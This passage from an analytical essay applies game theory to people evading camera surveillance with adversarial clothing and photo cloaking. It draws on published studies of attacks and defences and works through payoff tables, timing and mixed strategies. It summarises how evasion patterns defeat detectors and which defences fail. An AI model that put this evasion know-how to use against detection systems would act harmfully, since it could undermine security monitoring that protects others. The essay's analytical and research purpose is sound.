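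The argument has since spread to art. Illustrators use tools such as Glaze to alter their pictures so that nobody can train an image generator to imitate their style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues removed much of this protection with simple methods, such as adding random noise and then enlarging the picture with a ready-made program. They asked online participants to compare imitations made from protected and unprotected art, and concluded that a forger could easily bypass every tool they tested. These methods already existed when the tools came out, so a forger could have used them immediately. Glaze's developers responded with a new version that resists these methods, but it cannot protect pictures that forgers have already downloaded.

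General-purpose software has since made removal easier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that a ready-made image model outperformed a program designed to remove such protection. Some designers now try to anticipate the second move. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) describes a way of altering faces that is trained against simulated attempts to restore the original. The altered faces are harder to restore with the methods the researchers tested, but a real opponent can choose a different method later.

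With all these tools, the picture still contains the information they are meant to protect. A friend can still recognise the face, so a good enough program can too. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer to replace the face with a similar-looking one that has a different identity. A better recogniser would only read the replacement face more accurately. A patterned shirt has the same weakness as Fawkes, since any passer-by can see a person inside it. A mask that covers the face keeps the facial information from the camera altogether.

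### From photos to clothes

Shan and colleagues had already raised the second-mover objection to clothing in 2020. They wrote that patterned sweaters and similar accessories depend on full access to the exact model in use, and are therefore "easily broken" by any tracker that updates its model. They admitted that their own tool, Fawkes, was not future-proof either.

But a garment doesn't have to keep working for as long as a photo does. A posted photo serves as a reference for every later attempt to recognise the user, so a single success by the trainer, even ten years later, can expose her wherever there is a camera. A garment only has to work during each outing. If the detector misses the wearer on Tuesday and the system keeps no footage, a better detector installed on Wednesday can't undo the miss. In the worked example of the garment game, the operator's new detector arrives after 30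 outings and leaves the wearer 180 out of pocket, but she still benefited from the garment on those outings.

She can also replace the garment and leave the old one at home, where it can't expose her. The user who switched to Fawkes 1.0, by contrast, gained almost nothing because her older photos were still in the trainer's collection. Clothing therefore allows the arms race that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues rule out for photos, although the wearer has to buy another garment for each new round.

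Starting late also doesn't hurt the wearer. Even a perfect way of altering photos to poison training data would have come too late for most people, because a trainer can limit itself to photos posted before the first tools existed. *SoK* notes that evading recognition at the camera avoids this problem, since it works the same whether or not unprotected photos of the person are online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues limit their argument to poisoning and say that evasion favours the person doing it.

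Much of the adaptive trainer's advantage carries over to the operator. An operator can buy the shirt, just as a trainer can download the tool, and the wearer usually can't tell whether the shirt is working. Detection of the alteration could threaten her more than it threatens someone who alters photos. The changes Fawkes makes are hard for people to see, whereas an adversarial pattern is large and bright. Software that detects the pattern instead of the person could make her easier to pick out than someone in plain clothes. False alarms are a bigger problem for the operator, though, who may send a guard after someone wearing an ordinary loud print, while a trainer who wrongly flags a photo loses only that photo.

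### When the operator keeps the footage

The argument about posted photos also applies fully to video that the operator stores and searches again with a later model. The wearer can't change the pattern in the recording, and the operator can choose its software afterwards. *SoK* makes a related point about faces, describing evasion at the camera as "one-time protection" that doesn't account for what happens if the system adds the new images to its reference database.

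Suppose a search of stored footage finds the wearer on every outing it covers. This is a harsh assumption, but the operator is in no hurry and can run several models and check doubtful cases by eye. In the worked example, a missed outing is worth 10 to her and the shirt adds a 60% chance of one, so on average she loses another 6 for every outing still on file when the new detector arrives. The operator also has more reason to retrain, because retraining now recovers some past misses as well as preventing future ones.

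| Footage on file when the new detector arrives | Payoff to a wearer if the operator retrains | Wearers needed before retraining pays |
|---|---|---|
| none | −180 | 286 |
| last 10 outings | −240 | 244 |
| all 30 outings | −360 | 189 |

With all the footage on file, she has paid 300 for the shirt and put up with 30 uncomfortable outings in it for no benefit. (If the search still missed her on one outing in ten, she would lose 330.) People with more at stake can also lose. Someone who valued each missed outing at 30 came out 250 ahead in the original example, even though the operator retrained, but ends up 290 behind with everything on file. The temporary position depends on the wearer keeping what she gained before the operator responded.

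If the operator stores footage, a slow response no longer protects the wearer either. A detector that is ready only after the shirts have worn out would otherwise be useless, but the operator can still use it to search the old footage for her.

The oblivious response also puts stable positions at risk. If 100 people wear the example's shirt, retraining isn't worth the cost and each wearer gains 100. But if the operator has kept footage of all 100 outings and later buys a new detector for other reasons, it can find the wearers in that footage without paying anything to defeat the pattern. Each wearer then has a net loss of 500.

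These figures treat being found later as equal to being found on the day, which is often wrong. A man who wants to cross a shopping centre without setting off an alert has succeeded once he leaves. Someone at a demonstration may care much more about whether the police can trace her a year later. Timing also matters to the operator, since a guard can't stop a person who left the building last month. If late detection is worth less to the operator than live detection, retraining is worthwhile only with more than 189 wearers.

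The photo experiments also make the search look easier than it would be with video. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues assume that every collected photo comes with the right name, as photos from social media often do. A person detector run on old footage finds people but doesn't name them. To identify someone, the operator has to recognise the person's face or follow them to a place where something else identifies them. If the face is visible, a face recogniser may be able to find it in the recording directly, in which case the shirt never protected the wearer from a later search.

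How long the footage is kept matters as much as how good the later model is. If an operator records over its video after a month, it can't use a detector released in March to analyze footage from January. Where the detector triggers the recording, a wearer it misses may leave no footage at all for later models to analyze. People who post photos never have this advantage, because posting a photo makes it available to the trainer.

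The wearer is unlikely to know which kind of system she is walking past. In the example with 100 wearers, she gains 100 if nobody ever searches the old footage and loses 500 if the operator keeps all of it and a later model identifies her. The shirt is worth buying only if she thinks the chance of such a search is below one in six.

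## The case that evasion favours the wearer

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that altering photos can't protect people for long, but they take the opposite view of disguises worn in front of a camera. They write that evasion favours the person hiding, because "the defender must commit to a defense" and that person can adapt to it. The defender here is the operator, whose detector is already running when the wearer walks past. The designer of the clothes could have tested the pattern against that detector, or one like it, before printing it. On this account, the operator moves first by installing the detector, and the wearer responds with the garment.

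In the argument against fixed garments, the game starts later, when the garment is printed. A 2025 experiment on clothing provides enough numbers to estimate how much either side gains by moving last.

### Breaking a defence after its publication

Security researchers include the order of moves in their definition of an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls an attack adaptive if its designer builds it after the defence is completely specified and uses knowledge of how the defence works. If the defender then changes the defence, an attack is adaptive only if it accounts for the change.

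Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, showed how much this helps. They tested thirteen defences from recent papers at leading conferences, mostly designed to protect software that sorts pictures into categories. In nearly all the original papers, the researchers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences and reported that the defences held. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen, and most gave no real protection. One was supposed to detect and reject altered pictures, but on a standard collection of small photographs its accuracy fell to 0% and it rejected none of the altered ones. Another held up better, with accuracy falling from 55% to 37%. The researchers behind twelve of the defences confirmed the results, and those behind the thirteenth did not reply.

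No single method would have worked on all thirteen defences. The team read each paper, studied the code, looked for the component that mattered most and built an attack around it. Others had run an automated tool on four of the same defences, and it only partly succeeded on two that the hand-made attacks broke completely. The team benefited from going second because it knew exactly what it was attacking and had the skill to use that knowledge. It also altered image files directly, which is much easier than printing a pattern that has to work on moving cloth.

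Tramèr and colleagues add an informal theorem that supports the opposite conclusion. They write that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it, even if the defence is otherwise weak. They meant this as a warning against being impressed by defences that stop only old attacks. But such a defence may be enough for an operator facing one printed shirt.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that researchers seldom say who goes first or whether the game repeats. They think the defender has a significant advantage if the attacker goes first. An attacker who ignores the defender's model produces a fixed kind of input, which the defender can collect and train on, but inputs designed against the current model change whenever the model does. Gilmer and colleagues blame unclear rules for a wasted cycle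 of research, in which some teams published ways of spotting altered images and another team then designed images that escaped detection. Few of the teams proposing defences had said whether they were meant to stop only existing attacks or all future ones too.

Before a garment is printed, its designer can fit the pattern to the detector and adjust it whenever the detector changes. After printing, the pattern is fixed. Evasion therefore favours a designer who can keep printing new clothes, but it favours the owner of one garment only until the operator replaces the detector, unless the designer has prepared the garment for the replacement too.

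### Four sets of clothes and nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to do that in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. They suspected that published defences worked mainly because researchers had tested them on small patches, which cover far less of the body than a shirt and trousers do. One defence, feature norm clipping, limits how strongly any part of an image can activate the detector. Against a patch of the usual size, it kept the detector's average precision above 53%, compared with 37% for an undefended detector. When they made the patch one and a half times as wide and designed it against the defence, the benefit disappeared.

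The team therefore computed four patterns, each covering a shirt and a pair of trousers, and had them printed and tailored. All four targeted Faster R-CNN, the detector that had been harder to fool than YOLOv2 in the T-shirt tests of 2020. The first set targeted the undefended detector, the second a version hardened by adversarial training, and the third a version protected by feature norm clipping. The fourth, the ensemble set, targeted all three models together.

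The team included those two defences because, in simulation, only they had been much use against the pattern designed for the plain detector. The adversarially trained version had learned from photographs with faint added noise that changed no colour value by more than 4 parts in 255. Its training had not included patterned clothing.

Two actors wore the clothes and turned in circles in front of a camera four metres away. The researchers ran evenly spaced frames from the videos through the plain detector and nine defended versions. A frame counted as a miss if no box with a confidence score above 0.5 overlapped the wearer closely enough. The table gives the percentage of frames missed, averaged over all viewing angles.

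| Defence added to Faster R-CNN | What it does | Clothes for plain detector | Clothes for adversarial training | Clothes for feature norm clipping | Ensemble set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
| Adversarial training | trains the detector on faint noise | 5.47 | 76.56 | 7.81 | 64.84 |
| Feature norm clipping | limits strong signals inside the detector | 95.31 | 46.88 | 99.22 | 98.44 |
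| LGS | damps areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply | 28.12 | 78.91 | 13.28 | 82.81 |
| IDBD | filters areas of dense, irregular detail | 25.00 | 50.78 | 56.25 | 69.53 |
| SAC | finds patches and removes them | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
| APE | limits unusual signals in suspicious areas | 92.19 | 65.62 | 75.00 | 94.53 |
| UDF | puts a specially computed border round the image | 72.66 | 71.09 | 33.59 | 81.25 |
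| Jedi | finds areas of irregular detail and paints over them | 78.91 | 83.59 | 96.88 | 87.50 |
| NAPGuard | uses a second detector to find patches | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |

The clothes designed for the plain detector failed after a single response from the defender. The plain detector missed the wearer in 96.09% of frames, while the adversarially trained one missed her in only 5.47%, although nobody had trained it on clothes. But, consistent with Tramèr's result, new real-fabric clothes designed against the adversarially trained detector raised its miss rate to 76.56%.

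The ensemble set did best overall. Every defence, including the seven not used to design the set, missed the wearer in at least 64.84% of frames. Against the plain detector, the set did as well as the clothes designed specifically for that detector. Against adversarial training, it did about 12 points worse than the specialised clothes because its one pattern had to work against several detectors.

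With SAC or NAPGuard in place, the figures are exactly the same as with no defence. Both look for patches, and presumably neither recognised a whole outfit as one.

Most defences worked best when the actor stood side-on, probably because the camera then sees less of the pattern. When the actor faced the camera, the ensemble set beat every defence in more than 80% of frames. The set became less effective against most defences as the actor moved away, but averaged over all angles, it still worked in more than 20% of frames at every distance tested.

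### Solving the table as a game

Zhang and colleagues' table of results has the form of a game, although they did not analyse it as one. The evader picks a column, the operator picks a row, and the entry is the share of frames in which the system misses her. If clothes and defences cost nothing, one side's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose that the evader commits first and the operator sees what she is wearing. Backward induction gives the operator's best response to each set:

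| Evader wears | Operator's best response | Frames missed |
|---|---|---|
| clothes for plain detector | adversarial training | 5.47% |
| clothes for adversarial training | feature norm clipping | 46.88% |
| clothes for feature norm clipping | adversarial training | 7.81% |
| ensemble set | adversarial training | 64.84% |

She should wear the ensemble set, which guarantees her 64.84% whatever the operator does.

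If the operator commits first and the evader then chooses her clothes, the operator should choose IDBD. Her best answer to IDBD is the ensemble set, and the operator then misses her in 69.53% of frames. If the operator installs adversarial training, she wears the clothes made for that defence and it misses her in 76.56%. The figures for UDF and LGS are 81.25% and 82.81%, and every other row has an entry above 94%.

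The evader gets 69.53% if she moves second and 64.84% if she moves first, so she loses 4.69 percentage points by moving first. In the two-shirt example, by contrast, the operator always found her when she moved first.

Randomising closes the gap. Suppose the evader owns the ensemble set and the clothes made for adversarial training, and wears the ensemble set with probability *x*. The two defences that matter then miss her at these rates:

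- Adversarial training: 64.84*x* + 76.56(1 − *x*)
- IDBD: 69.53*x* + 50.78(1 − *x*)

The two rates are equal, at about 66.6%, when *x* is 11/13, or about 85%. The defences in the other rows all miss her more often, so the operator can't do better by switching to one of them. The operator can hold her to the same rate by running adversarial training with probability 8/13 and IDBD otherwise, so about 66.6% is the value of the game with mixed strategies.

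The second outfit helps the evader very little. It raises her guarantee by less than two points, and only if the operator chooses a defence without knowing which outfit she is wearing. If the operator can see the outfit first, the evader does best to wear the ensemble set every day.

She does much worse without the ensemble set. If she moves first, her best choice is the set made for adversarial training. The operator responds with feature norm clipping, and her guarantee falls to 46.88%. If the operator moves first, it again picks IDBD, and she gets 56.25% by wearing the clothes made for feature norm clipping. With mixed strategies, the value of the game is about 52.7%. Moving first now lowers her result by more than nine percentage points, twice as much as before.

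With these options, the evader gains more from preparation than from timing. Adding the ensemble set raises her first-mover guarantee by 18 points, while letting her move second would add fewer than five. Moving first is a severe disadvantage if her clothes are designed only for the detector already in place, but a small one if they are designed for several possible replacements.

The simulated version of the experiment gives the same ordering. It measures the detector's average precision, which the evader wants to lower. Average precision is 17.24% if she moves first, using the ensemble pattern, and 5.97% if the operator moves first. Both are far below the 88.52% that the detector scored on random patterns with no defence.

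But the best response differs between the two versions. In the simulation, Jedi was the most effective defence against the ensemble pattern. With real clothes, it came fifth and missed 87.50% of frames. An operator that chose its defence from simulations would have done 23 points worse than one that tested the actual garment. Seeing the evader's move is of limited use to an operator who can't predict which defence will beat it.

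### How far the result can be trusted

The gap between the two orders is small enough that a slightly different video could have changed it. Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of frames out of 128, so each entry probably comes from 128 frames. If so, 64.84% and 69.53% are 83 and 89 frames, a difference of only six. The contrast between 5.47% and 64.84% is far too large for a slightly different video to explain, although it also comes from only two people, both between 178 and 188 centimetres tall.

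The gap may also be an underestimate, because the designers made clothes specially for only two of the nine defences. IDBD looks like the operator's best commitment partly because nobody designed an outfit against it. An evader who knew that the operator had settled on IDBD could commission one, and it might well work in more than 69.53% of frames. If tailored clothes raised the success rate against every other defence above 76.56%, adversarial training would become the operator's best commitment, and the evader would gain almost 12 points by moving second.

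Counting frames also overstates the protection the ensemble set gives, as it did for the 2020 T-shirt. If frames were independent, the wearer's chance of ten misses in a row would be 67% against the plain detector, 1.3% against the adversarially trained one, and 2.6% if the operator had committed to IDBD. The order of moves would still make little difference, but the operator's response would remove nearly all of her protection. Misses come in runs, so her chance probably falls less steeply than this, and she would do better walking towards the camera than turning in circles. The drop still matters to whether the operator responds at all, because an operator gains far more from a defence that misses the wearer on 1% of outings than from one that misses her on 65%.

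The menu offers the operator only one defence at a time. An operator who ran adversarial training and IDBD on the same footage and accepted a box from either would miss the ensemble set only in frames where both failed. The published percentages imply a miss rate between 34% and 65%, depending on how often the two fail on the same frames. The menu also leaves out training a detector on the finished clothes, the most natural response for an operator who has seen a particular garment.

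Other defences are missing too. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested patches redesigned to beat several defences and found that some were much harder to beat than others. One of the most resistant, PAD, relies on a large and complicated model from which the designer can learn little about how to improve a pattern. But it takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video, though not for searching a short stored clip. In physical tests it also tended to mistake people for patches. Another defence, DIFFender, was fairly resistant because it includes a random element, which amounts to a mixed strategy within a single piece of software, so the designer can't predict exactly what it will do to an image.

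Some of the researchers behind the clothing study have since developed a stronger defence. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with a filter that blurs areas of unusually strong contrast at several scales. A fainter pattern can evade the filter, but adversarial training makes the detector resistant to faint patterns. A pattern bold enough to fool the detector is more likely to trigger the filter.

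The researchers simulated two older kinds of clothing pattern, redesigned with full knowledge of the defence. Adversarial training alone gave an average precision of 29% against one and 40% against the other, and the combination raised these to 70% and 55%. It also reached 100% on videos of real clothes that other designers had made years earlier for the plain detector. Full protection takes 56.8 milliseconds per image instead of 22.5. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 60% and 56% against the same two kinds of pattern for a detector trained on patches as well as faint noise.

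Neither team tested the ensemble set, and nobody has printed clothes designed against the combined defence. The 2026 results could mean that operators have found a lasting answer, or only that designers haven't yet responded. The difference hardly matters to someone who already owns the ensemble set, because her guarantee of 64.84% covers the ten rows in the table, and an operator can adopt an option outside the table after she has bought the clothes.

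The physical tests also covered only one detector, Faster R-CNN, which dates from 2015. In simulation, the researchers repeated the attack on FCOS, a detector of a different design, and no defence kept its average precision above 6.74%. Newer detectors are still vulnerable to clothes designed against them. *AdvTiles* targeted ten detectors, including YOLO26, from 2026. From most angles, its printed camouflage worked in more than 90% of frames, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. But the paper did not test any defended detectors, so its results describe the evader's advantage only before the operator responds.

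Finally, the designers had complete access to the models they were trying to beat, so they could run each one on their own computers and calculate how every change to the pattern would affect its scores. Weckert had no such access to the police cameras he wanted to fool. A wearer need not know the exact defence, since the ensemble set also worked against seven defences that its designers had left out. But all ten versions share the same underlying detector, so the 64.84% guarantee does not apply if the camera runs a different one, even if the operator never responds to her clothes.

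## The view that speed and information decide who moves first

The game starts when the shirt is printed in the argument against a fixed garment, but when the detector is installed in the argument that evasion favours the wearer. Zrnic and colleagues instead study contests in which both sides keep revising their moves, and they argue that the side that revises less often is the leader, regardless of who went first. Their subject is strategic classification, in which people change their data to get a better decision from software. For instance, a loan applicant might open several credit cards to raise a credit score.

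### Slow leaders and fast followers

Earlier work in this field assumed that the decision-maker moves first and that people adapt to each new model at once. Zrnic and colleagues instead have people revise their behaviour at fixed intervals and let the decision-maker choose how often to update its model. They call a decision-maker reactive if it updates more often than the people it judges, and proactive if it updates less often. An epoch is the time between two updates by the slower side. The slower side moves once at the start of each epoch, and the faster side then makes a fixed number of moves in reply.

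The contest can settle at either of two equilibria. In the decision-maker's equilibrium, the decision-maker has picked the model that serves it best once people have fully adapted to it. In the agents' equilibrium, people have picked the behaviour that serves them best once the decision-maker has fully adapted. The main theorem states that a proactive decision-maker ends up at the decision-maker's equilibrium and a reactive one at the agents' equilibrium. If the faster side has many moves in each epoch, it can find its best response long before the slower side moves again. The slower side faces that response for most of the epoch, so it does best to choose as a leader would, with the response in mind.

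The running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for many months, spammers should write whatever gets past it. If the email company retrains it every couple of hours and the spammers rewrite their messages once a week, beating the current filter is nearly worthless. The spammers' success then depends on how many messages get through after the retraining, so they should look for messages that lead the company to change the filter only slightly. Some ride-sharing drivers already plan around how software will respond. They have logged off together to create an apparent shortage, waited for the pricing software to raise fares, and then logged back on.

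### Why both sides may want the same leader

A second, more surprising theorem covers logistic regression, a standard method of sorting cases into two classes. Neither side does worse when the agents move first, and sometimes both do better. The reason is easier to see in a simpler case from the same paper, with round numbers added.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on one reported figure, and the best weight for that figure is 1 if everyone is honest. Each applicant can inflate the figure by up to 2 units, and the lender can change the weight but can't subtract the inflation. If the lender moves first, applicants inflate by the full 2 units whatever the weight is. Expecting this, the lender cuts the weight to 0.2, so each applicant gains 0.4 and the lender's avoidable loss is 0.40. If the applicants move first, they inflate by only 1 unit, because inflating more would make the lender trust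 the figure less. The lender then sets the weight at 0.5, so each applicant gains 0.5 and the lender's avoidable loss falls to 0.25.

Both sides benefit because both want the figure to stay meaningful. In a contest of pure conflict, the two sides share no such interest. Zrnic and colleagues note that following is then never worse than leading for either side, and is strictly better unless some pair of moves exists that neither side would want to change.

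The garment model with costs is not quite pure conflict, because both sides can gain by avoiding an expensive retraining. The 250 wearers can choose a pattern that adds a 60% chance of a miss or one that adds 80%. If the detector can't change during the life of the shirts, they should all wear the stronger pattern. Each then gains 300, and the operator loses 100,000. If the operator can retrain, the wearers do better to hold back and wear the weaker pattern. Each then gains 100, and the operator loses 75,000. The wearers show the same restraint as the loan applicants, but here only the operator ends up better off than when retraining is impossible.

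Zrnic and colleagues also consider what happens if people can choose their own pace. If both sides want to lead, each may slow down to become the leader, possibly until nothing happens. If both want to follow, they would presumably speed up instead, and the wearers would have to keep buying new clothes.

Adapting faster can also hurt a decision-maker. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) simulates lenders and loan applicants who gradually switch to whichever strategy has been working best. In one version, 85% of the applicants were creditworthy. When lenders adapted at the same pace as applicants, 30% of starting points led to the lenders' least preferred outcome, in which moderately strict lenders accept every applicant who fakes. When lenders adapted five times as fast, the share rose to 52%, probably because fast lenders relax their standards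 to win good customers before those customers have got used to strict ones. The result is of little relevance to cameras, because their operators don't compete for passers-by, but it is a reason not to assume that speed helps in every contest.

### A yearly detector and a five-year coat

Suppose an operator installs a new detector every January, and a wearer buys a new outfit each season, designed to beat the detector then in use. The winter outfit she buys in December is designed against the old detector and may fail in January, but from March her spring, summer and autumn outfits are designed against the new one. The operator is therefore the leader. Its new detector will face ten months of clothes made to beat it, so it should choose the detector that will do best against those clothes, even if another does better against last year's.

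Now suppose the operator updates its detector every month, and the wearer buys a coat in January 2027 and keeps it until January 2032. By February the operator has replaced the detector she bought the coat to beat, and over five years she wears it in front of about 60 different detectors. She is the leader, and the coat's performance in its first month hardly matters. She needs something like the ensemble set of clothes, but it was designed against three models, and her coat has to work against about 60 that don't exist yet.

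The coat fits the theorem better than the seasonal outfits do, because the theorem describes a large gap in speed. Zrnic and colleagues' simulations gave the faster side 100 or 200 moves per epoch, whereas four outfits a year leave only a small gap. But the simulations also ran for 50,000 epochs so that the slower side could learn from experience, which would take 250,000 years with a five-year coat. The coat's designer has to predict the operator's response because there is no time to learn it by trial and error.

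An operator that updates often is a follower in any useful sense only if its updates respond to the coat. A vendor could ship a new version every month, trained on much the same photographs, and get no better at detecting the coat, except by accident. Likewise, a new shirt with last year's pattern is not a new move. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) describes contests like this in terms of preparation. An attack becomes possible once the attacker has done enough work on it, and it benefits the attacker only until the defender has done enough work on a reply to that particular attack. The defender may be able to do some of that work while the attacker is still thinking. A vendor that practises on published patterns while designers are computing new ones would shorten its response delay without shipping updates more often.

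### What neither side can see

The model's assumption that people find out how they did is the one that fits clothing worst. After each interval, they observe the current software and their own loss under it. A spammer can count clicks, but someone who walks past a camera in a patterned coat sees nothing happen, whether the camera missed her or detected her and nobody acted on it. The reporter knew that the box around him had vanished only because he was looking at the screen.

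A wearer who doesn't know that her shirt has stopped working loses more money. In the worked example, she loses 180 if the operator retrains after 30 outings and she then puts the shirt away. If she keeps wearing it for the remaining 70 outings, she loses a further 1 per outing on average, or 250 in total. She also can't tell when to buy a replacement, so she can't keep to the schedule that would make her the faster side. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) mentions research by Ghalme and colleagues that quantified the "price of opacity" when people have to work out a hidden classifier for themselves.

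Zrnic and colleagues assume that the decision-maker can tell how quickly people are adapting, as large internet companies do by monitoring their data for shifts. A camera operator can miss this adaptation because the system's record of passers-by includes only the people it detected, and a shirt that works prevents detection. The operator may well hear about a new pattern from a newspaper before noticing anything in its own data.

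The model also has one decision-maker, while a coat passes many cameras. The wearer is the leader at a station that retrains its detector monthly, but the follower at a corner shop that hasn't updated its software since 2020. A coat designed against the shop's old detector may keep working for years.

### A first move seen through noise

A leader is a player whose move the follower sees, and economists have argued about how clearly the follower has to see it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the first mover loses its advantage if the follower's observation is even slightly noisy. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which one can read as two firms choosing how much to produce. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

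| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader produces a normal amount** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader should produce a lot. The follower then does best to produce little, and the leader gets 5. If neither sees the other's choice, the leader does better by producing a normal amount, whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and also produces a normal amount, so the leader gets 4.

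Suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is right 99% of the time, and both firms expect the leader to produce a lot. The follower will treat a report of normal output as a mistake and ignore it. The leader can then switch to normal output without changing the follower's choice, and collect 6. The expectation therefore can't hold, and the only pair of definite choices that can hold gives each firm 4.

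Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this depends on ruling out random choices. If the leader produces a lot 99% of the time, a report of normal output is as likely to be true as false, and the follower has a reason to take it seriously. The leader's average payoff is then 4.99. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the report is right at least three-quarters of the time.

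Bagwell's prediction failed in a test of a similar game, at least for people with a little practice. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, ran the game with 120 economics students in Berlin, with 20 leaders at each level of noise. By the fifth round, 19 of the 20 leaders facing 1% noise made the committed choice, as did 14 of the 20 facing 10% noise, up from 7 in the first round. With no noise, 14 of the 20 made it, apparently because some students had got bored.

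Later work replaced noisy observation with observation that lowers the follower's payoff. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small reduction wipes out the value of commitment, but that this value returns if the players are less than perfectly rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the follower choose how much payoff to give up for a more precise signal, and finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

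The leaders discussed so far want the follower to see their choice. A wearer in pure conflict with the operator wants to hide hers, so noise in the operator's observations can help her, but by Bagwell's reasoning it helps only if her choice is unpredictable. In the example with two shirts and two detectors, suppose the operator reads the day's pattern correctly 90% of the time. If the wearer always chooses shirt A, the operator can ignore the reading, run detector 1 every day and find her every time. If she tosses a coin each morning to choose a shirt, the operator has to rely on the reading, and she escapes on the 10% of days when it is wrong.

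### Announcing the odds

A leader can commit to odds for choosing among several moves, as well as to a single move. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a leader who can commit to odds does at least as well as if both sides moved at once. In outline, the leader can always announce the odds it would have used in the simultaneous game. The follower's best responses are the same in both games, so the announcement does not leave the leader worse off, and other odds may be better.

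In Bagwell's example, suppose the leader tosses a fair coin to choose between high and normal output, and the follower knows the odds but not the result. The follower then does equally well by producing little or a normal amount. If it produces little, the leader averages 5.5, more than it would by committing to either output. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through a similar case and points out that a leader who can't randomise gets none of this gain.

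The leader averages 5.5 only if the follower breaks a tie in the leader's favor. If the follower breaks it the other way, the leader averages 3.5. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved that in almost all games, if the best commitment is a random one, the follower has an equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. They also note that pure conflict is an exception. In the two-shirt game, a fair coin also makes the operator indifferent between its detectors, but the wearer escapes half the time whichever one the operator runs.

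In pure conflict, the order of moves doesn't matter if both sides can randomise and neither sees which move the other has drawn. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) recall in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the leader's best probabilities for choosing each move are then the same as when both sides move at once.

Korzhyk and colleagues wrote about police and air marshals, who use random commitments. At Los Angeles airport, police used a program based on a Stackelberg game to place road checkpoints and dog patrols, on the assumption that attackers would study the pattern of patrols over time. Police can draw a new patrol plan at random every morning, but the owner of a single coat can draw only once, when she buys it, and anyone who has seen the coat knows the result.

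### What a random choice guaranteed in 2017

Oh and colleagues studied users who alter their photos before posting them, and measured how much randomising helps. In their set of 4,820 Flickr photos of 366 people, the recogniser identified the person in 87.8% of the photos when they were unaltered. The user could choose among six kinds of alteration, and the recogniser had six ways of processing a photo to undo them. Each side knew the other's options. The table shows the percentage of photos recognised for the four alterations and two countermeasures that matter most.

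| User's alteration | Recogniser adds noise | Recogniser blurs |
|---|---|---|
| not prepared for any countermeasure | 15.0 | 22.2 |
| prepared for added noise | 4.6 | 23.6 |
| prepared for blurring | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| prepared for four countermeasures | 5.2 | 9.5 |

If the user must use a single alteration, the one prepared for blurring is the safest, since no countermeasure in the full set gets recognition above 8.6% against it. Using it 61% of the time and the all-round alteration 39% of the time lowers that maximum to 7.3%. The recogniser can keep recognition from falling below 7.3% by choosing between noise and blurring almost evenly. If the recogniser always used blurring and the user knew it, recognition would be 5.8%.

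Preparing the alteration for blurring improved the guarantee by 13.6 percentage points, and randomising then improved it by another 1.3. With Zhang and colleagues' clothes, too, preparation helped far more than hiding the choice.

The guarantee covers only countermeasures the user has thought of. Oh and colleagues considered a user who didn't know that the recogniser could add noise. She would always use the alteration prepared for blurring and expect a recognition rate of at most 5.8%, but the recogniser could raise it to 8.6% by adding noise. The increase is small because an alteration prepared for blurring also resists noise fairly well. Overlooking a retrained recogniser could increase recognition much more. The researchers acknowledge that each side's options may grow over time and that their method can do little about options nobody knows yet.

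### What secrecy and chance could give back to the wearer

If the operator has never seen a design, the wearer plays the simultaneous game instead of moving first. In the two-shirt example, that raises her chance of escape from zero to one half. But the pattern has to be in clear view of the cameras to work, so once she wears it, it stays secret at best until someone at the operator notices it in the footage.

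In the worked example, the wearer breaks even only if secrecy lengthens the response delay from 30 outings to 75. A public seller loses most of this extra time on the day the shirt goes on sale, which is one reason some projects keep their designs private. But keeping a design secret leaves few people to share the cost of creating it. If a pattern costs 20,000 to design and each shirt costs 100 to print, ten wearers would pay 2,100 each, and in the example none of them could gain more than 400 from wearing the shirt.

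Secrecy also doesn't protect the wearer from an upgrade that defeats the pattern by accident, since this can happen without anyone knowing about the pattern. It doesn't protect against a search of old footage with a later model either.

Random choice helps only if the wearer has more than one garment and the operator can't counter them all at once. Suppose an operator has a retrained detector for each of two shirts but can run only one at a time. Choosing a shirt by coin toss then raises the wearer's added chance of a miss from 10% to 35%. That is worth 1.5 per outing, or 300 over the 200 outings that two shirts last, which is less than the 600 the shirts cost. Someone who values each missed outing at 30 would come out 1,100 ahead. Both figures fall sharply if the operator trains one detector on both patterns, because it then no longer matters which shirt the wearer chose.

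The cost of retraining protects the four groups of 250 wearers, each of which has its own design. Chance does not protect them, although the arrangement may look like a random choice spread over a crowd.

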